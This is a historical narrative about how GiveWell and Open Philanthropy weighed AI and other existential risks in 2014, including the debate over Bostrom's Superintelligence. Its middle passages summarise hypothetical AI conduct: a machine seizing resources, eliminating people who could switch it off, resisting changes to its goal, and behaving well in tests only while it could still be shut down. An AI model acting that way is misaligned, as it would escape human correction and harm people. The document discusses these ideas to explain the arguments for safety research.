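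Part of the disagreement was over which disasters count. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human power over nature that stayed flat for most of history and shot up after the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really knows why this happened, so nobody can be confident that it would happen again after a catastrophe that left survivors. He therefore saw little point in separating extinction risks from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky replied that an event with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could make such fine estimates.

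Karnofsky was much more critical of how people used Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argument about the huge number of possible future lives. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he complained that people cited the essay to prove that existential risk was the best cause, although it did not discuss whether the risk was neglected. When he told people what he disliked about MIRI, the conversation always ended with "if there's even a chance…".

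Yudkowsky agreed that it mattered how neglected a cause was. He said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next donation should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation. He had recently told his own followers that another dollar would do more good at CFAR than at MIRI, because MIRI's fundraiser had gone better. He still thought everything in Bostrom's essay was correct, but he could see why they might all wish Bostrom had added a caveat. That seems fair to both sides, since a donor who accepts Bostrom's aim still has to find out where money would help.

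Karnofsky had other reasons not to focus only on the far future. He thought that people who simply tried to do good had a much better record than people who tried to predict the course of history. One colleague at GiveWell believed that they could not affect the far future at all and should relieve suffering now. Karnofsky gave this view and the far-future view closer to equal weight, instead of automatically favoring the one with the bigger numbers. MIRI's staff were less sure that ordinary progress was safe. They thought, with little confidence, that economic growth might speed up work on making AI powerful more than work on making it safe.

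When Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need before he tried to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI, Karnofsky answered "less than Good Ventures has". He wanted to look further into what was neglected, but he already believed that existential risks were a great opportunity and that there was "not nearly enough funding there".

### What the computer scientists said

GiveWell then interviewed people who worked on AI. It already knew MIRI's arguments and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid them so little attention. The earliest interview it published from this investigation was with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, on 19 February 2014. The conversation covered privacy, data sharing and computer viruses as well as very advanced AI.

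Nine days later Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, and Steinhardt spoke to Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell thought rapid progress and enormous commercial incentives had made it much harder to justify putting off the subject of AI risk. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he gave several reasons why his colleagues still put it off. Many associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. Some took any talk of danger as an attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and no international body set standards for the whole profession. Russell compared AI to nuclear power, which society will tolerate only if it seems safe, so researchers who wanted the benefits of AI had good reason to worry about its dangers.

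Russell thought the main obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework. One difficulty was defining what an AI should value. Training the system with rewards would not solve this, because programmers would still have to specify what earned a reward. Russell also distinguished agents from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether statements are true. He considered theorem-provers less dangerous because people would decide whether to act on their answers. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction, though Russell added that somebody would have to control who could use such a system.

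He suggested a one- or two-week retreat for about a dozen researchers. They might need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, and government science agencies might then pay for a full programme. For a funder, this proposal was much more concrete than Friendliness theory and probably cheap.

Russell was not neutral, because he advised a Cambridge centre that studied existential risk. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University gave Berger a somewhat different impression, saying in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that AI researchers were concerned about the societal risks of advanced AI. Both could be right if researchers worried about accidents and crime but gave little thought to losing control of a very powerful system.

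### Berger's ranking

By June GiveWell had looked briefly at most of the global catastrophic risks it considered promising, and Berger (2014) provisionally ranked them in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. Berger first applied GiveWell's three tests to the risks as a group. They did well on importance, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations, and on crowdedness, because insurers and governments tend to ignore very unlikely events and future people cannot vote or complain. They did badly on tractability, because humanity has little practice with such disasters and might have to get its response right the first time, and because a donor would struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk. Berger tentatively concluded that the strengths outweighed the weakness.

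To narrow the list, he argued that natural risks are smaller than risks that people create. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000-year period, their chance of surviving all 30 periods would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. They did survive, so the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years.

A 10% risk of natural extinction per 10,000 years is only about 0.1% per century, and humanity's survival so far makes even that rate unlikely. Berger thought the risks at the top of his list might carry a 1% or greater chance of extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, so natural extinction would be a much smaller danger. But, as Berger acknowledged, people can only make this calculation if their ancestors survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation also leaves out disasters that wreck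 civilisation without killing everyone.

Berger therefore checked individual natural risks too. An asteroid large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. NASA had tracked 93% of asteroids that size and found none on course to hit in the next few centuries, which left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the coming century. Huge volcanic eruptions were more worrying, with a chance of up to 1% per century, but nobody could prevent them. One reader asked whether humanity's long survival showed that it was also unlikely to destroy itself. Berger replied that technologies capable of global destruction had existed for only a tiny part of that time.

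Among the risks that people create, climate change already received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from American philanthropists, and nuclear security received tens of millions. Berger knew of no other global catastrophic risk that got more than single-digit millions. He would have chosen among the rest in this order:

1. Biosecurity, meaning protection against pandemics, biological weapons and dangerous research. The US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it, and thought that a donor might influence how the government spent its much larger sums.
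2. Research on geoengineering and on rules for its use. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet artificially, and it might be needed if climate change turned out far worse than expected. A small country might also be able to afford it alone, which could lead to conflict. Berger could find only about $10 million a year of funding worldwide. Some critics feared that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but he considered this relatively unlikely.
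3. Risks from artificial intelligence.

Biosecurity came first partly because it combined a credible present danger with a more speculative future one. The present danger was mainly natural pandemics, so Berger's general argument about nature does not fully explain the order.

Berger was not sure that AI belonged on the list. GiveWell had not finished investigating it, and most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. He was inclined to defer to them. But he had never seen credible researchers publish a rigorous defence of their lack of concern, and he thought it might be worth paying for one, even if they were right. Many researchers did want to prepare for accidents and AI-enabled crime, but he did not count those as global catastrophes. If GiveWell chose AI, he expected to spend less on it than on the other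 two.

Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found AI considerably more promising. He granted that most experts saw little to do yet, but thought the stakes justified the work even if it had a relatively low probability of making a difference. As far as he could tell, nobody was running a well-funded, full-time effort with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists. He guessed that the experts had simply not acted, rather than having good reason to be confident that nothing was needed, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

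This sounds a little like the "even a chance" argument that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, but he now had evidence of neglect and was talking about a low probability, not an infinitesimal one. He and Berger agreed on most of the facts, but Berger treated the experts' lack of interest as evidence that the risk was small, while Karnofsky treated it mainly as a gap that a donor could fill.

Nick Beckstead, then at FHI, questioned whether the experts were so unconcerned. In the comments on GiveWell's original post, he cited an FHI survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, of whom 29 had replied. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within two years, and a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, which Beckstead regarded as a substantial risk and probably an underestimate of what the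 researchers believed.

Berger distrusted a survey that 71 of 100 people had not answered. The main American AI association had held a panel that considered radical outcomes unlikely, and he preferred its conclusion. He also suspected that people are reluctant to give odds as long as 1,000 to 1, even for things they hardly believe. Beckstead answered that less worried researchers might have organised the panel, and that "unlikely" could easily mean a 5% or 10% chance. By the end, Berger agreed that the experts' views were compatible with probabilities high enough to worry about, and both thought it clearer that researchers saw little to do about the risk.

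### A new name

On 20 August, GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, gave two reasons. The partners ran the project together, so it should not carry only GiveWell's name. It was also becoming very different from GiveWell's search for proven charities that help the global poor. "Open" meant that the project would consider many possible causes and publish what it learned.

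GiveWell had explained the second reason more frankly earlier in the year. Donors trusted it because it backed its recommendations with extensive evidence. It wanted the other project to make bold grants, including risky or controversial ones for which such evidence could not exist. If people confused the two, a controversial grant might damage ordinary donors' trust in GiveWell. GiveWell did not mention AI here, but a grant for AI safety would have been hard to explain next to a recommendation for bed nets.

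GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project mainly through a rebranding. In *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*, Good Ventures (2014) described the change as a better way to communicate and said the partners would work as before. The project had a new name, logo and website, but its staff still belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures. GiveWell did not yet feel able to manage a full separation.

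### Where AI stood in October

AI had not moved up the list by the autumn. On 30 October, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders among global catastrophic risks and listed AI among several "potential contenders" that the staff were still looking into. Howie Lempel, who now led this work, was studying the top two in some depth and giving AI a briefer look. Beckstead was investigating further risks on contract and was due to join the staff in December.

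Karnofsky still hoped to choose causes by the end of the year but warned that the decision might slip by a couple of months. Good Ventures had made exploratory grants in American policy, and he expected the first ones for catastrophic risks soon. Open Philanthropy later explained that its staff had paused most of their investigation of AI when they heard about a conference on the subject planned for 2015, though they kept up with major new publications.

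The project became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017) announced in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

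## What Bostrom's Superintelligence changed

In June 2014, Berger ranked AI third among possible risks to work on. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few weeks later. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July, according to a bookseller's listing that BillK (2014) copied to a futurist mailing list. The American edition followed on 3 September, according to NetGalley's *Superintelligence* (2014), a page for reviewers. Karnofsky, who had skimmed the book before publication, expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, and the response greatly surprised him.

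### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far more capable than people in almost every field. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School, which hosted a talk on the book, it opens by arguing that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends mostly on what people do, because people are cleverer. If machines became much cleverer than people, our fate might depend on the machines in the same way. But people have the advantage of moving first, since they will build the machines.

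They might not have long to use that advantage. A program that was good enough at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version might make further improvements even faster. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom then argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. It might understand that people find this pointless, but that would give it no reason to stop.

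Almost any goal also gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and remove threats to that goal. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser explained this with the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would produce more digits, so the machine has a reason to take all the resources it can get. People might switch it off or build a rival, so it has a reason to get rid of them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would then calculate fewer digits. Setting a limit of, say, a million digits may not help, because a machine that can never be quite certain it got them all right could always use more computers to check.

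The argument depends on the machine acting on its own to achieve its goal and giving no weight to anything the goal leaves out, but the machine doesn't have to hate anyone. Someone who doubts that people will build such machines can accept the rest of the argument and still not worry much.

If the argument is right, people cannot rely on correcting their mistakes afterwards. A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe. Bostrom concludes that researchers have to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one.

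MIRI had been arguing most of this for years. Yudkowsky's paperclip example made the same point about goals, and "Friendliness" theory was MIRI's attempt to do the work beforehand. Karnofsky thought Bostrom's message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. The book's different reception therefore had a lot to do with how well Bostrom argued, who he was and when it appeared.

### The response in 2014

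Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in early August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking also warned about AI. Muehlhauser thought both men's comments seemed to draw heavily on *Superintelligence*. But the news story that prompted the best-known reply to them dates from 21 June, before the book came out, so the book probably did not start their worries.

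That reply came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) appeared on 14 November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. Lanier liked the algorithms but thought that people had built a religion around them, and that this did harm. Translation programs, for example, relied on examples from millions of human translators, but companies presented the programs as intelligent beings and did not pay the translators.

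Lanier also thought that fear of AI distracted people from more immediate dangers. He imagined cheap drones that kill people, and said society would have to deal with them whether terrorists or an AI sent them. Muehlhauser answered that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their muscles. This is a good answer to the drone example, because Lanier had specified the weapon in advance, and Bostrom was worried about a machine that could find or invent its own. His reply does not address Lanier's complaint about the translators, which could be right whether or not Bostrom is.

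A few days earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had told everyone to relax, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). His former company made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that circles a dirty patch until it is clean but does not know that humans exist. Brooks wrote that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise a cat but not to want anything. He argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of people, and would most likely take centuries to build.

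Bostrom's argument does not depend on malevolence, but it does assume a machine that understands the world well enough to outwit people, so Brooks's doubts about that were relevant. His forecast that such a machine was centuries away was harder to defend, because he himself cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that everybody was guessing. That should have made him less confident in his own forecast, which now looks far too long.

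Another contributor to the Edge exchange, the physicist Lee Smolin, thought people who worried about AI were simply extrapolating from Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Muehlhauser denied this. In a survey of the most cited AI scientists, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected it later than that. They wanted research to start early because they thought the problem would take decades to solve.

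The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argued that evolution had made some men want to dominate others, but that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Muehlhauser pointed out that this is the orthogonality thesis, which is a step in Bostrom's own argument. Pinker had presented it as a refutation without considering why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might still seek power. The writer Kevin Kelly did address this, saying it was unclear how an AI would benefit from making itself unalterable. On Bostrom's account, it benefits because it can then keep pursuing its present goal.

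Stuart Russell, whom GiveWell had interviewed in February, gave the most substantial reply on Edge. He thought many contributors were answering bad arguments, such as those about Moore's law or machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring better ones from Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro, a computer scientist, had also written about why a machine would have reason to protect itself and gather resources.

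Russell was concerned about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of whatever objective people give them. He argued that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it optimises over, it will often set the others to extreme values. A system that runs a factory to maximise output, for example, might drain the nearby river for a tiny gain if its objective didn't include the river. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

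This is the value alignment problem, or how to give a powerful AI system goals that match what people value. Russell said that researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around people. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values. Russell advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* reported his comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of their work.

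Russell also responded to Brooks's view that such AI was centuries away. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell admitted that this example proved nothing about AI, but it is a good reason not to rely on an eminent scientist's feeling that something is a long way off.

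Russell took AI risk seriously before the book came out. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, and in April 2014 FHI counted Russell's active involvement among the results of its efforts to raise awareness of AI risk. After the book came out, though, Russell, a leading AI researcher, was publicly defending Bostrom's side of the argument against well-known critics.

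### How the reception changed Karnofsky's mind

The best evidence that the book affected the movement's largest prospective funder is Karnofsky's 2016 account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any very important topic would have a community of qualified experts. Because hardly any experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that these related to his distinction between tools and agents.

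He began to doubt this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk.

*Superintelligence* then gave the experts a prominent set of arguments to criticize. Karnofsky found none of the explicit criticisms compelling, and he did not see any AI researchers use his own argument about tools. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, who were therefore unlikely to have had unstated rebuttals to them. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risk than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

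This is a sensible way to update, but if the critics weren't trying hard, their bad replies are only weak evidence that no good reply exists. Suppose Karnofsky had thought it 50% likely that experts had a strong hidden counterargument, and that if they had one, there was a 70% chance that somebody would publish it in the months after the book. When nobody did, his estimate that they had one should have fallen to 23%. If he had put the chance of publication at 20%, his estimate should have fallen only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be closer to what happened. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the Edge contributors had not had time to read the book, and Lanier was responding to news reports. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) criticizes the debate for having become mostly a referendum on how people felt about the word "AI".

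Karnofsky was probably also wrong, or at least ungenerous, about the tool argument. Brooks used the word "tool" but was mainly saying that machines with intentions were a long way off, so his article hardly counts as making that argument. But Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (December 2014) that the dystopian view was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". That is very close to Karnofsky's earlier point that a program can be very intelligent without acting on its own. Karnofsky may have missed the essay, or he may have wanted something more technical.

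Two things he would have learned without Bostrom had also made him care less about the distinction by then. One was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. It made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. The other was deep learning, which made it seem much less likely that people would be able to look inside an advanced program and see how it reached its answers, as he had hoped.

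Karnofsky's account also has the usual weaknesses of memory. He wrote it two years later, after Open Philanthropy had announced that AI risk would be a major priority, and it describes only his own thinking. In his June 2014 note on Berger's ranking, written before the book was published, he already guessed that experts had neglected the risk without good reason. In late October, almost four months after the book came out in Britain, his public update still ranked AI behind biosecurity and geoengineering.

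In a progress report from early 2015, closer to the events, Open Philanthropy mentioned *Superintelligence* only as a source of arguments it had wanted to ask computer scientists about. It called a conference in January 2015 "a major update". This does not contradict Karnofsky, since such a report would not necessarily record what had changed one person's mind. But it suggests that the book strengthened a view he was already moving towards, and that the conference did more to settle the matter for his organisation.

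The book's reception also created a new problem for him. He had just come to see the case for addressing AI risk, but if the book had persuaded other donors too, the cause might no longer be neglected.

### What was already under way

Several organisations working on AI risk were growing in 2014, and most of them had started before July. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded by physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Harvard statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014. FLI launched publicly at MIT in late May, and its page on the event is dated 24 May (Future of Life Institute, 2014). Notes of a conversation on 24 April mention the institute by name, so it was at least planned by then.

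At the launch, Tallinn joined a panel with the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the economist of technology Andrew McAfee and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The institute's mission covered new technologies in general, not only AI. The Future of Life Institute recalls that it began as a volunteer organisation, with Krakovna as coordinator. Some of the volunteers came from Harvard's student effective altruism group. By the autumn they were writing articles, trying to replace science fiction with science on Wikipedia's pages about existential risk, and planning conferences for academics and people working in AI. MIRI had some influence on the institute, since Tegmark had visited MIRI during a book tour and asked how he could help.

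The two British centres, FHI and CSER, needed money. On 24 April Nick Beckstead, then at FHI, interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run both. Beckstead warned in his notes, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), that he was likely to go easy on his own employer, but most of his questions were factual.

| | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Money in April 2014 | Budget of about £700,000 a year; reserves of about £100,000 | £60,000 in seed money from Tallinn, partly spent; £24,000 more; £50,000 a year promised, expected for three years |
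| People | 12 funded staff, 9 of them researchers | Three founders with other full-time jobs; Ó hÉigeartaigh moving to four days a week |
| Use for a small gift (roughly £60,000–100,000) | Reserves, student prizes, visits by journalists | Topping up the money for a first postdoc; an assistant project manager |
| Use for a much larger gift (£3 million or more) | A joint programme on existential risk; detailed studies of particular risks | A full-time director and 8–9 postdocs |

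FHI was much more secure than CSER, but more than 80% of its money came from two projects that were due to end in August 2015 and April 2016. The first paid Bostrom's salary, and FHI had not yet found replacement funding. About a year and a half earlier, FHI had found four applicants it wanted to hire but had money for only one. More recently, it could hire only one of two very good candidates for project management. CSER had not begun its research programmes. The European Research Council had nearly approved a large grant but turned it down, and CSER was preparing to apply to a foundation for £1.5 million.

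These figures help explain why Karnofsky thought a donor could make a difference. Good Ventures was considering at least $5 million a year for each cause it chose, and a small fraction of that would have paid for CSER's first postdoc. But FHI did not think money was its only limit. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that if it suddenly received £2 million, it would have more trouble finding good people, though he thought a more systematic search would solve this.

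From mid-September, Katja Grace, a MIRI researcher, led a weekly reading group on LessWrong that discussed the book a section at a time. Most participants already took AI risk seriously, so the group probably did more to improve their understanding than to recruit newcomers.

MIRI's technical research agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in late December 2014, is harder to classify. They set out problems they thought researchers could start on straight away, such as how an AI can trust a more capable successor and how it should reason about mathematical statements it has not yet proved. They also wanted designs that would let people correct an AI's mistakes. MIRI had been working on such questions before the book, but the agenda also provided something Steinhardt and Amodei had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that academics needed, a plain description of the problem. In Open Philanthropy's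 *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom recommended the agenda to graduate students, alongside mainstream work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. He thought the field was too young to settle on one approach.

### Waiting for Puerto Rico

FLI's biggest plan was a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Karnofsky's team had paused its investigation of AI risk for this event. The team had been interviewing mainstream researchers one at a time, and the conference would bring many of them together.

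The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg as participants; they had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and sold it to Google a year earlier. It also lists two of GiveWell's interviewees, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, the latter by then president of the main American AI association. But Bostrom and several other people from FHI, MIRI and FLI itself are on the list too. Because an organisation that wanted to reduce the risk had chosen the guests, the meeting was more useful for learning whether serious researchers shared the concern than for learning how many did.

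The Open Philanthropy Project arranged to send Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt. It ended 2014 without deciding whether to make AI risk one of its causes.
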